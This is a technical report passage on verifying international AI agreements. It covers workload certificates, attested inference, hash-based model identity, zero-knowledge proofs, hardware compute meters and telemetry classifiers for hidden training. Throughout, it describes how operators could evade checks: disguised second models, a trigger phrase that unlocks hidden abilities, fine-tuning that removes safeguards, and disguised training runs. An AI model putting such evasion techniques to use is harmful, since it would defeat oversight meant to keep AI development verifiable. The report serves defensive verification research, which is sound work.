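### Workload certificates

The argument so far holds only if the operator runs a program that the other state has approved. But AI companies change their serving software often. Asad and Grunseid's tests, which took several weeks, used two successive versions of one popular serving program. If approval took months, the operator would be left with slow software that perhaps had known security flaws.

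A workload certificate is a signed record of what a machine ran. Trusted software beneath the operator's program produces the certificate, so the operator could run its own code without having it approved. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work on chips with tamper-evident secure boot.

When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. It doesn't declare the code separately, because the trusted software can see what the operator loads onto the CPUs. The software then checks the declaration by examining the code, the data moving through the machine, or both. It might check whether the code has the expected structure, or whether the supposed weights move between chips the way weights normally do.

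Baker and colleagues give three options for where to run the checks. The trusted software could run them on the cluster. The verifier could run them in a confidential environment, which would keep the exact tests secret from the operator. This environment could also limit the answer to a few bits, so that little of the operator's information leaked. Or the software could sign a log for the verifier to test later. The same options apply to checking that the model has the properties the agreement requires, such as a satisfactory evaluation result.

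Nobody has yet solved the central problem, which is to confirm the declaration when the operator has disguised its code. Suppose the operator declares that region A of memory holds the tested weights and region B holds users' documents, but region B actually holds a scrambled copy of another model. The code runs the tested model on each question, discards the result, then unscrambles region B and answers from that. The hash of region A equals E, and the chips do use the tested weights in a calculation. To detect the fraud, the trusted software would have to determine which calculation produced the answer. Baker and colleagues warn against assuming that a cluster's inputs and outputs are what they appear to be, because weights can be hidden in harmless-looking data.

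One partial defense is to limit the space for a second model. In discussing devices that monitor network traffic, Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might upload enough data to fill most of a cluster's memory and check that the cluster can return it. The earlier example model has 4 × 10^11 parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. Eight B200 GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so about 660 gigabytes would be left over. A second model with as many parameters, compressed to half a byte each, would need only 200 gigabytes. The verifier would therefore have to fill the leftover space too, but the service needs some of it to handle requests.

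Another defense is to repeat some of the work. The verifier picks past questions at random, runs them through the declared weights on a computer both sides trust, and compares the answers. If a fraction f of the answers came from another model and the verifier repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − f)^n,

assuming that it recognizes a false answer when it sees one. With n = 500, the verifier would have a better than 99% chance of catching an operator who substituted 1% of answers, but only a 0.5% chance if the operator substituted one in 100,000. In practice, recognizing false answers is difficult because, as Tsyrulnikov notes, AI accelerators in commercial use generally do not reproduce the same output bit for bit. The verifier would have to allow small differences, and an operator might hide a slightly altered model within the allowance.

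An operator could also add noncompliant chips to a cluster, or use a malicious CPU to send unlogged instructions to a compliant GPU. Baker and colleagues suggest having chips check their neighbors and having the coordinating CPU list the cluster's chips in the certificate, so that any unauthorized addition or omission would show.

For verifying model identity alone, the approved program seems the better near-term choice. It needs a laborious review, but people already know how to review code. Workload certificates would cover far more kinds of work, but their central problem is still unsolved.

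### What exists in 2026

Most of the hardware and much of the software needed for the five premises are available. The prototype gives the best estimate of the overhead because its tests measured the evidence itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compressed only the largest.

| Operation | Share of running time that the evidence took up |
|---|---|
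| Fine-tuning | 0.1–2.3% |
| Compressing a model | 4.8% |
| Evaluating on a standard knowledge test | 0.9–11.2% |
| Chat session with 50 questions | 3.8–11.4% |
| Single answer | 46–66% |

Nearly all of the last figure comes from hashing the weights, which took about 27 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model, whether the session had one question or 50. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), another design of this kind, hashes the weights once when the program starts and reuses the result for every answer. At the prototype's speed, the 800 gigabytes of the larger example model would take about 24 minutes to hash, or less if the program hashed several parts at once. Reusing the hash is safe only if nothing can change the weights after the program loads them, so this approach relies more heavily on premise 5.

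Confidential mode also slows inference, by an amount that depends heavily on how well the operator sets up the software. The 1 to 3% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s was for well-configured inference, while standard configurations lost 30 to 40%. The main reason is that each command from the CPU to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer when encrypted, and generating one token can require many commands. In a test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the researchers recorded the sequence in advance and sent it as a single command.

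Schambach and colleagues found larger losses on an H200, where throughput differed by 35 to 63% between an ordinary virtual machine and a confidential one. The gap was widest when the GPU handled one request at a time. They used older software and a small model, so again much of the difference may be avoidable. Measuring the application as well did not noticeably affect speed.

These results are for one server. The prototype used one GPU and assumed that the weights fit in its memory. The 800-gigabyte model would fit on one server with eight B200s. A model spread across several servers would require evidence from several virtual machines, plus proof that they were working together on the same answer.

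*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. It found that none provides a certificate tying each output to the input, the weights and the protected environment, or offers attested inference through its public interface, although NVIDIA's confidential GPUs are on the market. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' intermediate reasoning, which lets each company recognize its own text when a customer sends it back, but an outsider can't use those signatures to find out which weights produced an answer.

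Ansari estimates that attested inference is two to three years from general use and that certificates for each output are five to ten years away. The second estimate seems too pessimistic as a forecast for commercial services, because several smaller providers already sign individual answers:

- *Verification guide*, from the provider io.net, describes a signature on every confidential response, made with a key that the protected environment generates.
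- NEAR AI returns a hardware-signed attestation with each request.
- Phala's *Verify signature* describes a receipt for each response but warns that ordinary client software does not check it.
- NanoGPT's *TEE verification* explains that only some types of reply have a receipt. On 19 November 2026, the company was blocking requests to eight of its listed models because verification was unavailable.

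A signature from attested hardware doesn't necessarily identify the weights. In io.net's guide, the customer compares the running container's hash with the hash in the latest official release. A state would still have to find out whether that container accepts only one set of weights.

Ansari's pessimism about security against a hostile state is better founded. *Beyond Training* rates none of its 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. *C8s* also assumes that whoever physically hosts the machines will not attack the hardware. An operator who extracted the CPU's signing key could forge the evidence for premises 2 to 4.

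### When two models count as the same

Comparing hashes is a strict test because changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, even if nobody could notice any difference in the model's answers. The hash also depends on how the developer stores the file. Tsyrulnikov's format allows the hash to cover a single weights file, several files joined in order, or a list that can include settings and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The same weights would have a different hash under each method, so evaluators and operators must agree on one.

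The most common reason for harmless mismatches is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. If an honest operator serves a quantized copy of the tested model, the hash will not match. But a provider may also quietly serve a more heavily quantized model than the one it advertises, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) mention in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. A state therefore can't ignore such mismatches.

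The hashes can also match even when the GPU computes with different weights. Tsyrulnikov points out that the hash identifies the stored file, but the serving program may quantize the weights after loading them. The receipt would contain E in either case. To account for this, either the approved program would have to use fixed quantization settings, or the evidence would have to include the settings used.

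Adapters are a clearer loophole. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without altering the original weights. If the receipt covers only the main weights file, the operator can add an adapter and the hash will still equal E. *Trusted Model Environment* avoids this by hashing the base model and its adapter together. Its adapter makes the model more robust, so omitting that adapter would matter as much as adding a harmful one. The design also includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question) in the evidence for each answer.

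Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and a small amount of training can have a large effect. Ansari warns that fine-tuning can remove safeguards a developer has trained into a model. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 examples in four and a half hours on one GPU. An operator could plausibly do this between two inspections.

A state might instead accept any model that behaves like the tested one. This would admit legitimate quantized copies, but also some dangerous models. Suppose an altered model behaves normally unless a question contains a secret phrase, which unlocks a hidden ability. Someone who knows the phrase could use the ability at any time, but the phrase would appear in only one in a million random test questions. By the same sampling formula, a state that asked 10,000 of these questions would have about a 1% chance of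 seeing the difference.

A third approach is to track how each copy was made from the original. Chantasantitam and colleagues produce signed evidence for quantization and fine-tuning as well as for answers. For quantization, the evidence includes the method and the hashes of the original and new models. A state could then check that evaluators tested weights with hash E, that a measured program quantized those weights into a file with hash E2, and that the service loaded a file with hash E2. The agreement would list the permitted methods, and any other change would require a new evaluation.

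Such a chain shows where a model came from but does not guarantee that it is still safe. Quantization can change behavior, and the states would have to judge how much change is acceptable. The simplest rule is for evaluators to test the exact files that the operator will serve, including any adapter, in the numerical format that the GPU will use. The states could then check that the served files have the same hashes as the tested ones. This rule would be inconvenient for a company that updates its models every week or lets customers fine-tune their own, so the agreement would also need the chain for those cases.

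### Proofs that need no trusted chip

All five premises depend on hardware in the operator's possession. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dependence. The operator sends each answer with a mathematical proof that certain weights, applied to the question, give that answer. Anyone can check the proof on their own computer without learning the weights or having to trust the chip or its manufacturer.

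Before any questions are asked, the operator publishes a short value that commits it to specific weights without revealing them. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) assigns this job to a trusted registrar, who checks the model's structure and publishes an identifier for it. Under a treaty, the registrar would also have to confirm that these are the weights evaluators tested, because otherwise the operator could produce a valid proof that it ran a different model.

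To make the proof, the operator rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations and shows that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck method lets the verifier check a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge and the operator replies, which halves the number of terms left to check. If the operator's sum were false, at least one of its replies would almost certainly be inconsistent. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the operator shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

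Xia and colleagues explain why such proofs take so many computing resources. GPUs for AI are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must account for every intermediate value, and these values take up far more space than the model. The operator also has to commit to all this data and move it in and out of memory.

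The table converts the figures Xia and colleagues collected into seconds of proving per token. The systems differ in security level, number format and input length, so the comparison is approximate.

| System | Model | Seconds per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 | one A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34 | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.7 | CPU server |
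| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 | CPU server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 | one H100 GPU |

zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass over an input of 2,048 tokens. At 50% utilization, an H100 could do the underlying arithmetic in about a tenth of a second. Even allowing for the A100 being an older and slower chip, proving takes thousands of times longer than running the model. DeepProve's proofs take between 1 and 3.7 seconds to check.

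The company Attestable has reported a far better result, 53 tokens per second on one H100, for a model more than 100 times the size of the Gemma 3 in the table. At that rate, a service producing a billion tokens a day would need about 220 H100s to prove them all, compared with about 4,500 A100s at zkLLM's rate. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company had not said by 12 August 2026 which proof system it used, and had released nothing that would let others repeat the test. A rival state couldn't rely on the proofs until its own experts had examined the method, since a flaw could let the operator prove false statements.

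The operator could sign a receipt for every answer and prove only a random sample chosen by the state. If 100 answers were false and the state sampled 1% of all answers, it would have a 63% chance of choosing at least one false answer. The operator would be unable to prove that answer, even if it had stolen a signing key and forged a perfect receipt. This would probably cost much less than proving every answer, and it would reduce the state's dependence on chips that the operator controls.

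Xia and colleagues note that the provers they measured first convert the model's values to whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, so the proof applies to that converted version. If the service runs the usual version on its GPUs, its answers may differ slightly from the ones the operator can prove. The proof does not establish whether the two versions count as the same model. It also covers only the answer it comes with, not what else the operator's chips were doing.

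The proofs also rest on assumptions. Some systems build their commitments from elliptic curves, while others use only hash functions and error-correcting codes, which Xia and colleagues consider plausibly secure even against quantum computers. After the disclosures of December 2026, a state choosing a proof system for a long-lasting agreement would have good reason to prefer the second kind.

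## Measuring training compute

A hash can identify a model's weights, but it does not show how many operations went into them. To verify a training cap, a state needs that number for every model. Today's attestation reports support only an upper limit on what a group of chips could have done:

operations ≤ chips × peak speed × time.

### What the capacity bound can show

Suppose an operator presents valid reports from 1,000 AMD MI455X GPUs, which would fill about 14 Helios racks, and the state wants to know how much they could have computed in 90 days. The reports give the number of distinct chips and their model. The peak speed comes from AMD's published specifications, and the time comes from the calendar. Ninety days is 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, so with 16-bit numbers the bound is

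1,000 × (5.03 × 10^15) × (7.776 × 10^6) = 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is well below a limit of 10^26. But the same chip runs faster with smaller number formats. AMD gives a peak four times as high for FP8, an 8-bit format, and eight times as high for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale factor. The table also shows the totals at an assumed utilization of 40%.

| Number format | Total at peak speed | Total at 40% utilization | Utilization needed to reach 10^26 |
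|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | impossible in 90 days |
| FP8 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 64% |
| MXFP4 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 32% |

The state can't tell from the reports which row or column applies. The chips may have performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is under the limit, or 1.3 × 10^26, which is over it. The last row is plausible, since AMD promotes the MI455X as making 4-bit training practical. An agreement could narrow the range by giving less weight to low-precision operations, but the state would need to know the precision to apply that rule.

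Even an exact total would not show whether the operator broke the limit, because the limit applies to each model separately. An operator whose chips performed 1.3 × 10^26 operations broke it if all the operations went to one model, but not if they were divided equally between two unrelated models. A low total does not prove compliance either, because the chips may have been finishing a model that had already used 9 × 10^25 operations elsewhere.

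At their peak 4-bit speed, 1,000 of these GPUs could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The state could rule out a violation over a whole year from the chip count alone only if the operator owned at most 78 of them, slightly more than one rack.

### Counters already on the chip

NVIDIA's data center GPUs can measure some of what the bound leaves out. They contain performance counters, circuits that record how busy each part of the chip is. According to *Profiling*, NVIDIA's guide to its monitoring software, an administrator can read the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices) were active, along with memory use and the traffic between GPUs. The software takes one reading per second by default and can take up to ten.

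A verifier could roughly estimate operations by multiplying this activity by the chip's peak speed and the length of the interval. In one example from the guide, an A100 GPU shows about 93% tensor activity while performing about 253 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The A100's peak is 312 trillion, so this method would give 290 trillion, about 15% too many. One likely reason is that a heavily loaded chip runs below its top clock speed. The reading also combines half-precision and integer instructions in one figure, so the verifier would need a breakdown by number format.

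A 15% error might be tolerable, given that the European Commission accepts 30% in developers' own estimates. The operator's control over the readings is a more serious problem. Anyone with administrator rights can pause collection, and the software then returns blanks. The software also can't take some readings at the same time, so it alternates between them and fills the gaps by sampling. The readings are averages and don't identify the program responsible. Ansari considers repurposed counters the cheapest of three designs for an on-chip meter but the weakest against a hostile operator, partly because software accesses them through firmware interfaces.

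NVIDIA could probably close part of this gap with new firmware that added up the counts inside the GPU and put the total in a signed measurement. The operator could then withhold the total but not change it. The firmware would have to preserve the total through a restart, or the operator could reset it by switching the machine off.

Confidential mode remains an obstacle for any tool outside the GPU. According to the *Known Issues* page in the documentation for NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler, profiling does not work on a GPU in "any Confidential Computing mode". That should include devtools mode, although NVIDIA says elsewhere that devtools mode leaves the counters on.

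Firmware inside the GPU could instead read the counters privately and release one signed figure a day. An outsider could learn little about a model's design from that figure. No published NVIDIA document describes such a feature.

### A usage allowance built into the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting the limit into the chip's own circuits. The design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right, and keeps its own usage allowance:

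1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance by a set amount.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

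The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. Because a fault in any part of the chip spoils the overall result, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The part of the block that checks signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie estimates that the whole block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

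The design works like a prepaid electricity card. The authority knows how much allowance it has issued, and the chip can't exceed it. To hold the 1,000 MI455Xs below 10^26 operations in total, the authority would give each one less than 10^23. It would first have to work out how many arithmetic operations correspond to one operation of a block, and the ratio may differ between number formats. But utilization would no longer matter, because an idle chip uses none of its allowance.

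The allowance limits chips rather than the models that the treaty claim concerns. At 40% utilization with 4-bit numbers, the 1,000 GPUs would use up their allowance after 72 days and stop, even if they had only answered hospital queries. To keep them running, the authority would have to issue more allowance, which would work equally well for training.

Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), suggested a licence that counts clock cycles and needs only new firmware. This design is easier to build but measures compute less accurately. At its top clock speed, an MI455X can perform about 2 million operations per cycle with 16-bit numbers and about 17 million with 4-bit numbers. A limit on cycles therefore leaves the same eightfold uncertainty as the capacity bound.

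Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. A state openly attacking chips it possesses is a harder case, which Petrie calls the ambitious threat model. The main version of the block also checks ECDSA signatures with a key that nobody can replace after manufacture. Petrie recommended mixing in blocks that use other kinds of cryptography, or none, in case someone broke one kind. That precaution has looked essential since the disclosures of December 2026.

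Licensing also creates a political problem, because whoever issues the licences can refuse them. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one party to be able to disable their chips remotely. Some proposals would spread that power by requiring several governments to agree, but nobody has worked them out in detail.

### A separate guarantee processor

A chip designed for speed is hard to secure and for outsiders to inspect. The alternative is to leave the GPU mostly alone and put a simpler device next to it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, develops this idea, known as FlexHEG.

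The design consists of a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the GPU and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the GPU must pass through the processor, which can then encrypt everything that goes out and identify which other chips receive it. Engineers could publish the processor's whole design, which NVIDIA would be unlikely to do for a GPU, and each state could take apart a random sample of the processors to confirm that they match the published design.

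The network card is the most promising place to add the processor to existing machines. It already carries traffic between servers, and some data center companies replace it with their own. A network card might also be able to read the GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing this, so NVIDIA might have to change that mode.

The guarantee processor still needs a way to count the GPU's operations. Petrie and Aarne assume that it can keep a running total, and suggest basing this on performance counters, the code sent to the GPU, or power use. Each of these could give a misleading count. As a safeguard, the processor could recompute a random portion of the GPU's results. For this they would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main computing units.

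Their time estimates depend on who builds the device. Chipmakers might need one to four years to add it to their leading designs, and older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the device proved easy to retrofit, an outside group could perhaps deploy it in two to four years, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million. The estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 80 person-years of work for basic rules, not including the work of combining the parts. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

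Progress so far is modest. Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures power, and they hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development.

| | Performance counters | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | NVIDIA, for debugging | Petrie | Petrie, Aarne and colleagues |
| What it measures | activity of parts of the chip | operations permitted by each block | operations, and data passing between chips |
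| New hardware | none | new chips | a network card or similar device, plus an enclosure |
| Readiness | in use, but unsigned | design on paper | early prototype for power only |
| Likely time to widespread use | not estimated; needs new firmware | 5.5 to 8 years | 2 to 4 years retrofitted, 3.7 to 7.9 built in |

The figure for security blocks comes from an estimate Ansari cites for on-chip meters in general. Under that estimate, development would take 18 months to 4 years, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

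Ansari favors repurposed counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. That seems sensible, although Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at an unknown cost per device. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past conduct.

### From operations to a model's total

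Even if every chip had a perfect operation counter, the state would have to work out which model each operation was for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data center for inference and 20% for training, when the whole site is working on a single model. A developer could also present consecutive stages of one training run as several unrelated runs.

Checkpoints complicate the arithmetic further. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during or at the end of training. The operator can resume training from it months later, on different chips, or use it as the starting point for several models. Suppose an operator trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations. One team then trains a chat model from the final checkpoint with 2 × 10^25 more, and another trains a coding model from the same checkpoint with 3 × 10^25 more. The operator then makes a merged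 model by averaging the two models' weights, which takes almost no computation.

| Model | Operations that contributed to it |
|---|---|
| Base | 6 × 10^25 |
| Chat | 8 × 10^25 |
| Coding | 9 × 10^25 |
| Merged | 1.1 × 10^26 |

Suppose an operator trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, trains a chat model and a coding model from it, and then merges those two. The merged model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds a limit of 10^26 even though no single run did. To calculate that total, the state has to count the base run only once, because adding the chat and coding totals would count it twice and give 1.7 × 10^26. The four models' totals add up to 3.4 × 10^26, but the chips performed only 1.1 × 10^26, so a state that expected the two figures to match would suspect an honest operator. The state therefore needs a record of every run and the checkpoints from which each one started.

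Petrie and Aarne designed a log that would keep this record automatically:

1. The operator switches each GPU off and on again, to clear its memory.
2. The guarantee processor gives the new session an identifier and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the GPU sends data to another, the processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have influenced the data and the number of operations in each.
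4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. For a session that it already lists, it keeps the higher count.

The total for a piece of output is the sum of all the c_i, where c_i is the count that a log holds for session i. Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the logs kept only a single running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

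A log covering a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes. A full description of the computation would be far larger, growing by a gigabyte every second on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, by Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate. A signed copy of the log can accompany data that leaves the cluster. In the example above, the logs for the chat and coding checkpoints would both list the base model's sessions, and merging the logs would count those sessions only once.

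The log counts every operation that could have influenced a result, which differs from the legal definitions. If a small model learned from a large one's outputs, the log would include the large model's training, but the European Commission's rules leave it out. The log can also miss work that the Commission counts. For example, if 100 GPUs each generate a practice problem and send it on for training only if it passes a test, the work of the GPUs whose problems fail never enters the trained model's log. The parties would have to choose a definition that the hardware could apply.

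An operator could also try to hide operations from the count by exporting a partly trained model and bringing it back as ordinary "external data". Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect samples of incoming data and approve its hash, or that the system delay unexplained data. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, an operator could still reach 10^27, but it would need about ten stages and roughly two and a half years. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without approval or delay, provided the log recorded the running total.

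### Repeating parts of a training run

A state could check an operator's account of a training run without a meter on any chip. In partial re-execution, the verifier repeats randomly chosen pieces of the run on a computer it trusts and compares the results with the operator's. According to Ansari, Jia and colleagues introduced the underlying method, called proof-of-learning, and Shavit adapted it for regulation. It works roughly like this:

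1. During training, the operator saves checkpoints W0, W1, W2 and so on, and records the code, the data and the order in which it used them.
2. It hashes each checkpoint and gives the hash to the verifier at the time, or has firmware on the chip store it, so that it can't rewrite the history later.
3. After the run, the verifier picks a segment at random, say from W6 to W7.
4. The operator supplies both checkpoints, with the code and data for that segment. The verifier confirms that the hashes match.
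5. A trusted cluster starts from W6, repeats the training and arrives at W7′. If W7′ is close enough to W7, the segment passes.

As with repeated answers, an exact match is unlikely, so the states would have to agree on how much difference to allow.

If the segments pass, the state has evidence that the declared code and data turn each checkpoint into the next. It can then calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of data, using the same 6ND estimate as before.

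The fewer false segments there are, the more segments the state must repeat to find one. In the earlier example of 3.6 × 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s over 84 days, saving a checkpoint about every two hours would divide the run into 1,000 segments. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 20 hours to repeat one segment and a little over eight days to repeat ten. If 300 of the segments were false, repeating ten would almost certainly catch at least one. If only ten were false, the chance would be about 10%. To raise it to 95%, the state would have to repeat about 260 segments, which would take seven months.

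A few false segments could hide a lot of training. For example, the operator might secretly train the model on other chips for weeks and present the result as the product of a single two-hour segment. The verifier could improve its odds of catching this by first repeating the segments where the weights changed most or the model suddenly got better.

Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake results it never computed by designing code and data to pass the test. In a crude version, the "training data" would contain the finished weights in disguise and the code would copy them into place, so the trusted cluster would reproduce W7 exactly. An inspector might notice this by reading the code, but Baker and colleagues list detecting subtler tricks as an open research problem.

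The method also depends on where the run began. If W0 is supposed to be a new model with random weights, the state should check this, for example by generating the weights itself from a random number chosen beforehand. Otherwise W0 could contain months of earlier training. Repeating a segment also doesn't show how much compute was used to produce the data. If another model wrote the training text, the operations it used would be missing from the calculation unless the operator declared them.

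Both states would have to trust the cluster that repeats the segments, because the operator must hand over its weights, code and data. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and run the machines inside a building where the operator controls what leaves. The operator would block radio signals, search staff for storage devices as they left, and allow the verifier only a small amount of output.

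Attestation could make the operator's records harder to fabricate. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of training. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded on the machine, and a session key signs the code and data loaded later. A state could require such a record for every segment of training and rerun only a few segments to check the hardware. But an operator could do other training with software that keeps no records, and an undeclared run would have no checkpoints to sample.

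## Telling training from other work

To verify the workload claim, or to find out what the chips did outside the declared runs, a state needs evidence of the kind of work the chips were doing. No instrument can supply that evidence until an agreement defines the kinds of work, and the boundary between training and inference is less clear than it sounds.

### Where training begins

The simplest definition of training is based on the operations a job performs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three parts: a forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions; a backward pass, in which the chips calculate how to adjust the weights; and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Inference consists only of forward passes, so a rule could count a job as training whenever it includes an optimizer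 update.

Reinforcement learning fits this definition badly, because most of the work may go into generating answers. By the earlier estimate, generating a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, and training on it takes about 6N. If the model trains on a fraction p of the tokens it generates, the share of operations that are inference is

2 / (2 + 6p).

When a model trains on text it generates, generation accounts for 25% of the arithmetic if the model trains on every token, but 77% if it trains on a tenth of them. Generation's share of chip time is usually higher, because memory speed limits generation and leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If generation used the chips a tenth as efficiently as training, it would take up 77% of the time even when the model trained on every token.

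The operator can also split the work between sites. Suppose 9,000 GPUs in one data center generate answers and 1,000 GPUs in another train a model on them. The larger site does most of the computation for the training run, but it complies with a rule that defines training by optimizer updates because it never performs one.

A rule could instead count as training any work that contributes to a model's weights. This would cover the 9,000 GPUs and a data center that generates training data for someone else's model. But applying the rule requires knowing where the generated text goes afterwards, which no sensor on the chip records.

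Small updates during service cause the opposite problem. A company might adjust a small adapter every night using the day's conversations. This is training under either definition, though few states would want to prohibit it. An agreement could ignore updates below a certain size, but the allowance would have to be very small. One percent of a year's computation on 10,000 H100s is about 1.6 × 10^24 operations at 50% utilization, which exceeds the strictest training limit among the 2025 treaty proposals.

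| Work | Training, if updates define it? | Training, if any contribution counts? | What the rule would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | no | yes | whether generating and updating chips belong to one job |
| Generating data for another model | no | yes | where the text may go |
| Nightly update of a small adapter | yes | yes | a minimum size |
| Training steps whose results the operator discards | unclear | no | whether the computation alone is a violation |

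The rule would also have to set the unit and time period for classifying work. If a chip trains for four seconds in every ten and runs inference for the rest, second-by-second measurements would show some training, while an hourly measurement would show mostly inference. The rule would need to cover non-AI work, such as physics simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move such work to other chips, or that the two sides could agree on a way to check it. The parties would have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate and what an inspector may do after one.

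### Readings from inside the chip

NVIDIA GPUs continually provide simple readings to their management software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether nine of these readings are enough to recognize training. The readings cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing each way over the link to the host. Sampling them once per second did not measurably slow the GPU.

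Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs. They then used a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify each 30-second window as training or not. It was correct 98.2% of the time. Accuracy was above 99% on each type of GPU when they trained the program only on the other eight, so a state could perhaps develop a classifier on its own chips.

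The program needed patterns over time because a simpler measure, the amount of arithmetic per byte fetched from memory, did not reliably distinguish training from other work. That amount is usually high in training, but 101 of the 286 kinds of non-training work the researchers tried on an H100 fell within the same range.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against deliberate evasion, a kind of test Ansari had found missing. Over five rounds, they alternately invented disguises and retrained the classifier. The 20 families of disguise included changing how hard the GPU worked, imitating other kinds of job, and mixing training with inference. The classifier nearly always recognized a disguise once it had seen examples of it. To simulate an operator using a new disguise, the researchers withheld each family in turn from the classifier's training data. Average accuracy was 95.2% on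 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. The classifier did worst on a disguise that exploited such knowledge and made only very small weight updates, detecting 42.6% of the training.

These error rates allow a comparison between telemetry and attestation. In the earlier example, a state put the chance that cluster B was training at 20%, and valid attestation reports left that figure unchanged. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of training windows and 3.06% of other windows. By Bayes' rule, one flag would raise the state's estimate from 20% to about 89%, and one window without a flag would lower it to about 0.3%. But against the hardest disguise, a window without a flag would lower the estimate only to about 13%, assuming the same false-alarm rate.

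Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a burden on a large site. Ten thousand GPUs produce 28.8 million half-minute windows per day, so an honest inference provider would trigger about 880,000 flags. An inspectorate would have to look for flags that persist over time or appear on many chips at once. It could not simply multiply the probabilities for successive windows, because a harmless job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next.

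The tests covered at most eight GPUs at a time, all in one server, so they may understate how well the method works on large jobs, because GPUs that train together exchange data in distinctive patterns. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs, even when the researchers left that type of disguise out of its training data.

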